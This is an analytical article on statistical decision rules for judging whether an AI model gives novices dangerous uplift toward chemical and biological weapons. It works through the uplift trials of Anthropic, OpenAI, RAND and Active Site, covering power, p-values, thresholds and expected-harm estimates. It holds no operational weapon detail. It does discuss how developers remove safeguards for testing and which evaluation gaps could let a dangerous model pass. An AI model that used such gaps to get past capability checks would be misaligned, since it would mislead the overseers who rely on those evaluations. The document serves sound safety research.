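# Decision rules for declaring that an AI model has crossed a novice weapons uplift threshold

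## What an uplift trial measures and what a decision rule must do

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance at a task, compared with similar people using other tools. Companies that build the most capable language models run these trials on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because their public commitments depend on the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of these commitments. OpenAI commits to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic commits to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy CBRN weapons.

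An uplift trial measures how much better or worse people with access to the model do than people without it. The company must then decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Many of these trials are small, so the same difference could come from a dangerous model or from chance. The decision therefore depends on how the company interprets the data as well as on the data itself.

### The parts of a trial

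The participants are novices, meaning people with a basic technical education but little or no hands-on experience of the task, though trials differ in whom they count as one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant laboratory techniques. Half of their 153 participants came from biological fields, and 18% from the humanities or other non-scientific disciplines. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon required participants in three of their four weapons domains to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not completed a degree in it. Both samples stand in for would-be attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting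 standard for such evaluations, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to assume which traits matter, such as education or experience with AI, and recruit for those.

A random draw then decides who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might choose to use it, and their better results would look like an effect of the model. Randomisation stops participants' traits from influencing who gets the model, even traits nobody thought to measure. Without it, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers may find that AI use and good performance go together but cannot show that one caused the other. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician make the draw from a public source of random numbers, so that nobody could tamper with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025)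 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls its weapons-planning trial "controlled" but does not mention randomisation.

The control group uses the internet alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is already public and only what the model adds counts as uplift. Keeping AI out of this group takes effort now that search engines answer queries with AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI tools. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the model does the task alone, to separate real collaboration from cases where the person just passes on the model's answer.

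The group with the model usually gets a version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes the released version refuse harmful requests. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges. Testing with the safeguards on would be circular, since the trial is meant to help decide whether the model needs them.

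Participants in an uplift trial produce either a written plan or laboratory work. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The consultancy Deloitte graded each plan against a rubric and gave every participant a percentage score. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, and its main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Plans are far cheaper to collect, but they leave out manual skill and access to materials, and Anthropic describes text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world uplift.

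Some trials measure help in creating a plan separately from help in improving one. Gupta and colleagues had one group plan with the model from the start, one plan without it, and one plan without it on the first day and revise with it on the second. In at least one domain, the two effects had opposite signs.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

The definitions below use a hypothetical trial in which ten novices attempt a task with only the internet and ten others attempt it with both the internet and the model. Two people in the first group succeed, and four in the second do.

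The uplift ratio is the model group's success rate divided by the control group's, and the difference is the model group's rate minus the control group's. If 40% of the model group and 20% of the control group succeed, the ratio is 2× and the difference is 20 percentage points. When the outcome is a score, group averages replace success rates. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2×, but the differences are 1 and 40 percentage points. The control group's success rate also limits the ratio, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. With a control rate of 20%, the highest possible ratio is 5×.

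Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right if novices cannot do the task unaided, but the flag is unreliable in a small trial. If one novice in five can do the task unaided, a control group of ten will still contain no successes about 11% of the time, and the flag will be raised by chance.

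People often mistake a third measure, the odds ratio, for the uplift ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the invented trial has odds of 4 to 6 with the model and 2 to 8 without, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.7 and an uplift ratio of 2. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with a model were 4.16× more accurate and gives an odds-ratio interval for that figure, but the accuracies it reports, just over 17% with the model and about 5% without, have a ratio of roughly 3.4. A company that had promised to act at 4× would need to have specified which ratio it meant. Usage of the word "uplift" also varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that OpenAI uses it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants in the comparison.

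### What chance does to a small trial

Ten people are a sample of all the novices who might have taken part, and another ten would have given another count. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It is large at this size. Where the true success rate is 20%, a group of ten will contain four or more successes about 12% of the time, which is the very result that the model group produced. (This and the other calculations on the invented trial assume that each novice succeeds or fails independently of the rest.)

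A confidence interval is the range of values for the true uplift that the data do not exclude at a stated level of confidence. For the invented trial, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5× to 8.6×, using a standard approximation that is rough for groups this small. The data are therefore compatible with a model that halves novices' success and with one that multiplies it by eight. The 95% means that if the developer repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The top of the range, here 8.6×, is the upper confidence bound. With a hundred people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.3× and 3.2×.

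The p-value measures only how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Six people succeeded in the invented trial. If all six would have succeeded in either group, a random split of the twenty participants would put four or more of them in the model group about 31% of the time, so the (one-sided) p-value is 0.31. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is far from significant. That does not mean the model is probably harmless, because the calculation assumes the model made no difference and measures only how surprising the data would be under that assumption.

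Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a safety decision, the natural size to use is the minimum effect of concern, which is the smallest true uplift that would justify stronger safeguards. This example assumes that the minimum is 3× and that the model really does triple novices' success rate, from 20% to 60%. With ten people in each group, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level will reach significance about 42% of the time. In the other 58% of trials, the developer will find "no significant difference" even though the model has reached the level of concern. This result is called an underpowered null, because the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect that matters.

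By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 35 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting that tripling, the level of power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. But uplift trials are long, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes, which makes large samples hard to get. Hong and colleagues describe their own trial as underpowered because they sized it for success rates that proved far too optimistic.

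### From a result to a declaration

Declaring a crossing means treating the model as having reached the threshold, so that the safeguards tied to it apply. The two possible errors are a false alarm, which is declaring a crossing when true uplift is below the minimum effect of concern, and a miss, which is not declaring one when true uplift is at or above that minimum. This definition of a false alarm is broader than the textbook false positive, which requires a true effect of zero. If the minimum is 3×, declaring a crossing for a model whose true uplift is 1.5× is a false alarm, even though the model does help.

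A decision rule is a procedure, fixed before anyone sees the data, that determines, for every possible result, whether the developer declares a crossing. It must cover results that are hard to interpret, such as a control group with no successes or a confidence interval that runs from harmless to alarming uplift. In the invented trial, the same data from twenty participants lead to different decisions under different rules. A developer who declares a crossing only when the difference is statistically significant would not declare one, and neither would a developer who requires a measured ratio of at least 3×. A developer who declares a crossing unless the upper confidence bound is below 3× would declare one, because the bound is 8.6×.

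Fixing the decision rule before a trial matters because the results can be interpreted in many ways, and a company with a release date has an interest in choosing a more lenient interpretation. Gupta and colleagues scored plans on several technical and operational measures, in two kinds of comparison and four weapons domains. They argue for settling the criteria before data collection to prevent rationalisation afterwards.

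*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a prototype protocol with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from such a study, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do. That description is surely useful, but the premise is hard to reconcile with company policies that attach safeguards to a threshold. Under such a policy somebody does give a go/no-go answer, and a developer who doesn't write down a decision rule still applies one that others can't see.

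A usable decision rule must not clear a dangerous model because the trial was uninformative, or declare that a harmless one has crossed the threshold because of noise. Always declaring a crossing would avoid the first error but not the second, and never declaring one would do the reverse. For a trial of a given size and design, adjusting the rule's cutoff to make one error rarer generally makes the other more common, but better data can reduce both.

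Anthropic similarly distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is meant to establish that a model is below a threshold. If the model misses certain performance targets, the company concludes that it lacks the capability. A rule-in evaluation sets a higher bar for success because it is meant to show that the model has crossed the threshold. Failing to rule uplift in is therefore not a reason to rule it out, and the invented trial does neither for an uplift of 3×. Nor is the distinction enough to determine how to interpret a particular trial. Anthropic says that rule-in evaluations typically involve human uplift trials, but it used the trial in the same document to inform a rule-out decision.

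The consequences of a declaration depend on the developer's policy. At Anthropic in 2025, a declaration triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines measures against misuse of the model with security controls against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). According to Anthropic's announcement of these protections, the higher standard applies if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 for the second reason, calling this a "precautionary, provisional action" and stating that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. For a decision rule, this counts as declaring a crossing, because the safeguards apply whatever the company believes about the true uplift.

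Provisional measures can last. Anthropic later reported that it had been working to improve the ASL-3 safeguards ever since. A declaration can also lead a developer to change the model. After finding material uplift in one weapons domain, Amazon trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters before release. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the test, and the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

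## Setting the smallest uplift that counts as dangerous

A significance test compares the measured uplift with no uplift, so a developer can run one without deciding how much uplift would be dangerous. Every other decision rule requires a minimum effect of concern. A developer who acts on the measured multiple must choose which multiple triggers action, and one who relies on the upper confidence bound must choose the value it has to stay below. An equivalence test checks whether uplift is too small to matter, so the developer must define "too small". Minimising expected loss requires an estimate of how much harm each level of uplift would add.

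A decision rule based on a significance test still needs a minimum effect of concern. Without one, nobody can work out how many participants the trial needs, and a very large trial would raise alarms about trivial effects. With 10,000 people per group, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 21% would be significant on a one-sided test at the 5% level, although few people would demand new safeguards for an uplift of 1.05×.

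### Thresholds in words

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe their thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A critic of the policy objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. The difference matters because OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

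In 2025, Anthropic set its threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, measured against the tools available in 2023. Both companies use an older baseline than a trial does, because a trial's control group has today's internet. If novices can do more with today's internet than they could in 2021 or 2023, a trial will understate uplift as the policies define it.

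Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) refers to uplift for actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the right quantity, but the definition gives no figure for uplift. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, requires signatories to include a safety margin for the limits and uncertainties of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories choose the size of the margin.

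Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that pre-set capability levels proved "far more ambiguous" than the company had anticipated. It explains that evaluation science could not show whether models that had clearly approached a threshold had also passed it. Better measurement would help, but evaluators cannot determine whether a model helps "significantly" until somebody defines the word.

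### From expected harm to a minimum uplift

One way to set the smallest dangerous uplift is to start from the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year times the probability that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten novices a year seriously attempt an attack, that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. A model that triples the chance of success raises this to 3,000, adding 2,000 expected deaths a year. A developer unwilling to add more than 500 would have to act when the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. In general, the uplift ratio at which a developer should act is 1 plus the ratio of the additional harm it will tolerate to the expected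 harm without the model.

The calculation assumes that the model changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds. If word spread that attacks had become easier and the number of attempts doubled, the same threefold uplift would raise expected deaths to 6,000. An uplift trial cannot detect a change in the number of attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, contains the most detailed public calculation of this kind. Righetti considered lone attackers who try to cause an epidemic, and broke the risk into six parts: how many people have the relevant education and money, how many of them could do the laboratory work, how many could also carry out the operation without being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how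 many people would die.

Righetti then estimated what would change if AI raised the share of science graduates who could build a known virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%, and also helped them draw up workable attack plans. He assumed that such a model would also double the success rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 20% to 40%, and the rate at which graduates attempt an attack. In his estimate, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, the 12,000 additional deaths would cost roughly $100 billion, which he notes would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

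Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI help runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, gave a median of 8,000. The result depends heavily on the indirect effects. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000. A developer who worked backwards from a tolerable number of deaths would therefore get a wide range of possible minimum effects and have to choose one. Still, the calculation shows which assumptions most affect the choice, so other people can dispute them, which they can't do when a threshold is defined only by the word "significantly".

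### Anthropic's 2.8×, 5× and 80%

Anthropic has published figures and also had a trial to apply them to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

The figures first appeared in February 2025, in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Anthropic states that it "pre-registered" (recorded in advance) an average score of 80% in the group with the model as indicating ASL-3 capabilities. It attributes the two multiples to "further threat analysis". According to that analysis, a total uplift of at least 5× in a "real-world" trial would result in significant additional risk, and an uplift of at most 2.8× would keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic does not describe the multiples as pre-registered, so readers cannot tell whether it chose them before or after it saw the trial's results.

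Anthropic disclosed little about how it derived the multiples. Where it states them, it does not give the number of attempts, the unaided success rate, the harm per success or the additional harm it was willing to accept. It withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. It uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from uplift in a test. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it developed its threat models with experts from Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others.

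The multiples are unlikely to have come from Righetti's model. Righetti refers to a document from July 2025, five months after Anthropic first published the multiples. Anthropic cited the model in a February 2026 Risk Report, but to support the general claim that AI could make attacks more likely.

In its Safeguards Report, from the same month as the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that confident quantitative statements about expected catastrophic damages were "not currently feasible". That is hard to reconcile with a limit as precise as 2.8×. The two are compatible if the limit is a working figure from a rough model, but then it should have come with a range, as Righetti's estimates did.

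Under the expected-harm formula, if attempts and harm per success stay the same, a model with an uplift of 2.8× adds 180% to the existing expected harm, and one with 5× adds 400%. With Righetti's baseline of 2,000 deaths a year, that would be 3,600 and 8,000 additional deaths a year. Anthropic may have used quite different inputs, and its safeguards would reduce the harm in practice. But a developer that calls 2.8× acceptable is accepting almost three times the baseline risk, and the public can't judge that decision without knowing the baseline.

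Anthropic also left open what to do with a result between 2.8×, which was the top of the acceptable range, and 5×. The evidence summary in the February 2026 Risk Report lists a single "ASL-3 threshold" of 2.8× and doesn't mention 5×.

### Ratio or difference

Two models with the same uplift ratio can add very different amounts of harm. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are the same, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% adds forty times as much expected harm as raising it from 1% to 2%, although both double the rate.

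The additional harm from a model equals the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in the success rate and the harm per success. In the invented example with ten attempts a year, a developer willing to accept 2,000 additional expected deaths could tolerate an increase of 0.2 percentage points, whatever the baseline success rate without the model. The equivalent ratio is 3× if the baseline is 0.1% and 21× if it is 0.01%. A threshold stated as a ratio is therefore incomplete unless the developer also states the baseline it assumed.

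The ratio of success rates is more useful than the difference for extrapolating from a trial to the real world. Suppose a model raises success on a laboratory exercise from 20% to 40%, and a real attack has a 0.1% chance of success. Adding the same 20 percentage points to the real attack would make success about 200 times as likely, which is absurd. It is more plausible that the model would double the chance to 0.2%, though nothing guarantees that the ratio will carry over. It seems best to define acceptable harm as a difference in the real-world chance of success, and to use the ratio only to extrapolate from the trial.

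Researchers have used both scales. Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, wrote about its lessons in February 2026 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, not as a proposed threshold. He argues that such a difference would now be easier to interpret because the trial established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. A rise of 15 points from 1% is an uplift of 16×, but from 40% it is less than 1.4×.

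When one threshold is set in percentage points and another as a multiple of the unaided success rate, that rate also determines which is stricter. Righetti's 2025 scenario puts the unaided rate at 1%, so its rise of 10 percentage points is an uplift of 11×. A developer with a limit of 2.8× would act much earlier, once success passed 2.8%. But if 25% of novices could do the task unaided, a rise of 10 points would be an uplift of only 1.4×, and that developer would not act. The two thresholds coincide when the unaided rate is about 5.6%.

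### The ceiling on a percentage score

In the trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, the control group's plans scored 25% on average. Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the uplift ratio would have been 4×, below the 5× line. In February, the two control groups averaged 24% and 27%, so the highest possible ratios were also below 5×, at about 4.2× and 3.7×.

In May, Anthropic also added an alternative to the 5× criterion, so that significant additional risk would follow from a total uplift of at least 5× "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8". The card does not define raw uplift where it uses the term. The new criterion could mean that the group with the model scores at least 80% on average, which would carry over the pre-registered criterion from February. It could also mean that this group scores at least 80 percentage points more than the control group, which is closer to the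 ordinary meaning of "uplift". The table shows what each criterion would require at different control averages.

| Control group's average | Score needed for 2.8× | Score needed for 5× | Score needed for a difference of 80 points | Uplift ratio at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 90% | 8× |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 4× |
| 25% | 70% | 125% (impossible) | 105% (impossible) | 3.2× |
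| 40% | 112% (impossible) | 200% (impossible) | 120% (impossible) | 2× |

Raw uplift more plausibly means an average score than a difference. If it meant a difference, no result in the May trial could have met either criterion for significant additional risk, and a company is unlikely to have added an alternative criterion that was also impossible to meet. On the average-score reading, the trial could have met the raw uplift criterion with a score of 80%, which corresponds to 3.2×. The trial's working threshold for significant risk would then have been well below the 5× that readers would take from the card.

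The highest possible uplift ratio falls as the control group's average rises. If the control group averages 40%, even the 2.8× limit would require the AI-assisted group to average 112%, so a developer that relied on that limit alone would clear every model it tested. Search engines with AI summaries, an easier task or a more generous grading rubric could each raise the control average without any change in the model.

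A developer can avoid the ceiling by choosing a task that novices rarely complete unaided, but then the control group may have no successes. With pass/fail outcomes, the developer could instead use the odds ratio, which has no upper limit. If the control group's success rate is 25%, a fivefold increase in the odds raises it to 62.5%, which is only 2.5 times as many successes. A developer who wanted to limit expected harm would therefore have to derive a new threshold for the odds ratio. Whichever measure it uses, a developer should check before the trial that the threshold is attainable at the control average it expects.

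### Applying a real-world figure to written plans

Anthropic derived its multiples for a "real-world" trial and then applied them to written plans. It accepts that written plans are the weaker proxy for an attack, but says it uses a similar threshold "in order to be conservative" when it rules out ASL-3 capabilities. Its reasoning seems to be that someone with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory, so uplift on paper should exceed uplift in practice.

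Practical obstacles shrink the difference in success rates, but not necessarily the ratio. Suppose that the model raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 25% to 50%, and that 4% of people with a workable plan can carry it out. Overall success rises from 1% to 2%, so the difference falls from 25 percentage points to 1, but the ratio is still 2×. If the model also helps people solve laboratory problems, so that 8% of those with a workable plan can carry it out, overall success rises from 1% to 4%. The real uplift is then 4×, but a developer who looked only at the plans would measure 2×.

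Rubric scores add another complication, because a plan with most of the right steps can still fail. Suppose an attack needs five independent steps, and novices get each one right half the time without the model and three-quarters of the time with it. The average score rises from 50% to 75%, an uplift of 1.5×, which is below 2.8×. The chance of getting all five right rises from about 3% to about 24%, an uplift of 7.6×, which is above 5×. In Anthropic's trials, every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without the model, so both groups scored zero on complete success and the uplift ratio was undefined.

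A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides some support for Anthropic's position. AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on completion of the whole sequence. Righetti writes in an article for METR that this surprised most domain experts and forecasters, who had seen models outperform specialists on written biology tests. In that case, results on paper did overstate practical help. But the trial was underpowered, and it did not compare uplift in planning with uplift in laboratory work. Righetti also warns that such trials may underestimate what a model can do for a determined user. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, which might have helped the model diagnose failed experiments.

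The research institute Epoch AI similarly says in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing evaluations arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, and that settling the matter will probably take studies in which people do physical work. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in activating the ASL-3 protections, because the existing tests show that the risk is plausible.

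Anthropic's reply therefore depends on the untested assumption that the ratio of plan scores is at least as large as the ratio of real-world success rates. Anthropic could test this on a harmless task by having novices write a plan and then carry it out, with and without the model, and comparing the two ratios.

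## Declaring a crossing when the difference is statistically significant

Researchers analysed the first published uplift trials much as they would a drug trial, by checking whether the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. Under this decision rule, the developer starts from the hypothesis that the model gives no uplift (a true ratio of 1×) and declares a crossing only if it can reject that hypothesis, usually with a p-value below 0.05. The test is normally one-sided, because a model that made novices worse at the task would not require safeguards.

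### The case for the rule

If a model provides no uplift, a developer using this rule will declare a crossing in at most 5% of trials, regardless of the number of participants or the difficulty of the task. The rate is lower in small trials. The standard test for pass/fail results is Fisher's exact test, which compares the observed result with those expected from randomly splitting the participants into two groups. With ten people per group and a true success rate of 20% in both, it reaches significance about 1.5% of the time.

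This protection is worth having because safeguards that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones from biologists. A company can also get it without first settling how much uplift is dangerous. And because 0.05 is a convention from medicine and other sciences, it is hard to accuse a company of choosing it to suit its own model.

### The RAND and OpenAI trials

In early 2024 the research organisation RAND published one of the first trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The researchers gave twelve teams of three people seven weeks to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had a different language model as well. Eight experts rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the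 ratings into a single viability score. Each team was supposed to include somebody with relevant biology experience, so these were not novice teams.

On average, teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' "capability frontier" as assistive tools, but said they had not measured how far beyond.

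That is a lot to conclude from four teams against four. Suppose the researchers had simply ranked the eight plans and applied a one-sided rank test. There are 70 ways to divide eight ranks between two groups of four, and only the two most extreme have a p-value below 0.05. Either all four plans made with the model would have to beat all four made without it, or at most one of the sixteen pairings could go the other way. (Mouton and colleagues used a different test, but no test can get much out of eight plans.)

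The teams also differed greatly from one another. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) highlighted an extra team that RAND added partway through, whose members knew language models very well. Its plan scored almost twice as high as those of the corresponding regular teams. RAND itself thought that team composition mattered more than access to a model. If so, the differences between teams could easily have hidden an effect of the model.

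OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had the model. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers. On a 10-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41.

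Only the students come close to being novices, but their result is harder to interpret because they used the standard version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students' smaller gain may therefore partly reflect the safeguards.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said the effect was too small to be conclusive.

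### The dispute over multiple comparisons

According to a footnote in OpenAI's publication, the difference would have been statistically significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

OpenAI ran 50 one-sided tests, one for each combination of five outcome measures, five tasks and two groups of participants. If GPT-4 had made no difference, about two or three of the tests would still have given p-values below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. If it corrected for all 50, a difference needed p < 0.001 to count as statistically significant.

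The correction reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 people per group, a single test at the 0.05 level has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average). At the 0.001 level, the chance falls to about 27%. So the more outcomes a developer measures, the less likely any given one is to trigger a declaration.

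The psychologist Gary Marcus criticized OpenAI's interpretation in *When looked at carefully, OpenAI's new study on GPT-4 and bioweapons is deeply worrisome* (2024). According to the online summary *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, he claimed that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical methods and so underestimated the effect. In one of his examples, reported in the article *Uplift*, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it.

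This 4× measured uplift is not significant even without correction (Fisher's test, one-sided p = 0.17). If 16% and 4% were the true success rates, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 22% of the time. Three extra successes on one task out of five could well be luck, so Marcus's example is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, but it is much better evidence that the trial could not have shown GPT-4 to be harmless.

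Both sides have a point about the correction. Choosing total accuracy after seeing that it was significant would be the kind of selection that corrections are meant to prevent. But total accuracy was an obvious choice for a main outcome, and if OpenAI had named it as such beforehand, no correction would have been needed and the same difference would have counted as statistically significant.

Marcus also argued that, with biological weapons, even a tiny effect could change the world for the worse. This argument does not depend on the correction. Taken literally, it supports a test against zero, because it sets the minimum effect of concern at almost nothing. But a trial would have to be enormous for a null result to rule out an effect that small, and search engines would probably fail the same standard.

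OpenAI acknowledged that its null result came from a study of 100 participants, which could detect only very large effects. It also noted that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas in evaluations of model risk a false negative may do much more harm. OpenAI concluded that access to the research version may help experts find information about biological threats. RAND, whose result was also non-significant, had concluded that the models were not capable enough for the task. Neither organisation had made safeguards depend on the p-value, but if they had, both would have cleared the models they tested.

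### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial, run for the research non-profit Active Site in summer 2025, avoided most of these problems. It had 77 participants with language models and 76 without. Its single main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, using harmless materials).

Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79× (95% confidence interval 0.24× to 2.62×, one-sided p = 0.759). The table shows this result and the results for the individual tasks, including a warm-up exercise in pipetting and a final task in measuring RNA.

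| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Uplift ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79× (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05× (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25× (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85× (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54× (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
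| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58× (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

A developer who declares a crossing only when the main outcome is statistically significant would not declare one here. But the trial had little chance of producing a significant result. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed at least 13, a measured uplift of about 2.6×, for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05.

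From pilot work, the researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and they calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. A separate survey of subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The molecular cloning results upset both predictions. The researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would complete that task, but 18% did.

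Using the success rates they actually observed, Hong and colleagues put the trial's power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. At a control rate of 6.6%, those correspond to uplift ratios of roughly 1.9× and 2.7×. Even on these figures, the trial would have missed a true uplift of 1.9× almost two times in three. (A direct calculation for Fisher's test, which is more cautious than the usual approximations, puts the power at an odds ratio of 3 closer to 60%.)

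The result is therefore an underpowered null, which does not show that the models had no effect. The same trial contains several signs that the models helped a little. The clearest is in cell culture, where the p-value was 0.059 among all 153 participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with the models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Participants with the models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

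A decision based on cell culture alone would have changed with one more success in the model group or a different statistical test. The extra success would have lowered the p-value for all participants to about 0.04. Hong and colleagues had originally registered a z-test, an approximation that works badly when few people succeed, and replaced it with Fisher's test before they learned which group was which. That change was sensible for the main outcome, but the z-test also gives about 0.04 on the cell culture figures.

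There are also reasons to be cautious about the cell culture results. Excluding people with poor attendance can undo the balance that randomisation created, because access to a model may affect who keeps attending. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. They argued, fairly, that each task measured a distinct skill, but a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after pipetting would have set the cutoff at 0.0125, which neither cell culture result would have met.

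The researchers also divided the tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group did better on every step except the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, gives the count as 16 of 17.) If the steps were independent coin tosses, a result like that would occur about once in 180,000 attempts. But the steps are far from independent, because the same people attempted all of them and anyone who never started a task failed every step in it. A statistical model that treated each task as a sequence gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

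Finally, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a mild starting assumption about plausible effects to give a probability for each possible level of uplift. They estimated an uplift of 1.42× for a typical laboratory task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true value lay between 0.74× and 2.62×. The probability that the models helped at all was about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32×, although the raw ratio was 0.79×. The raw ratio is based on nine successes, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

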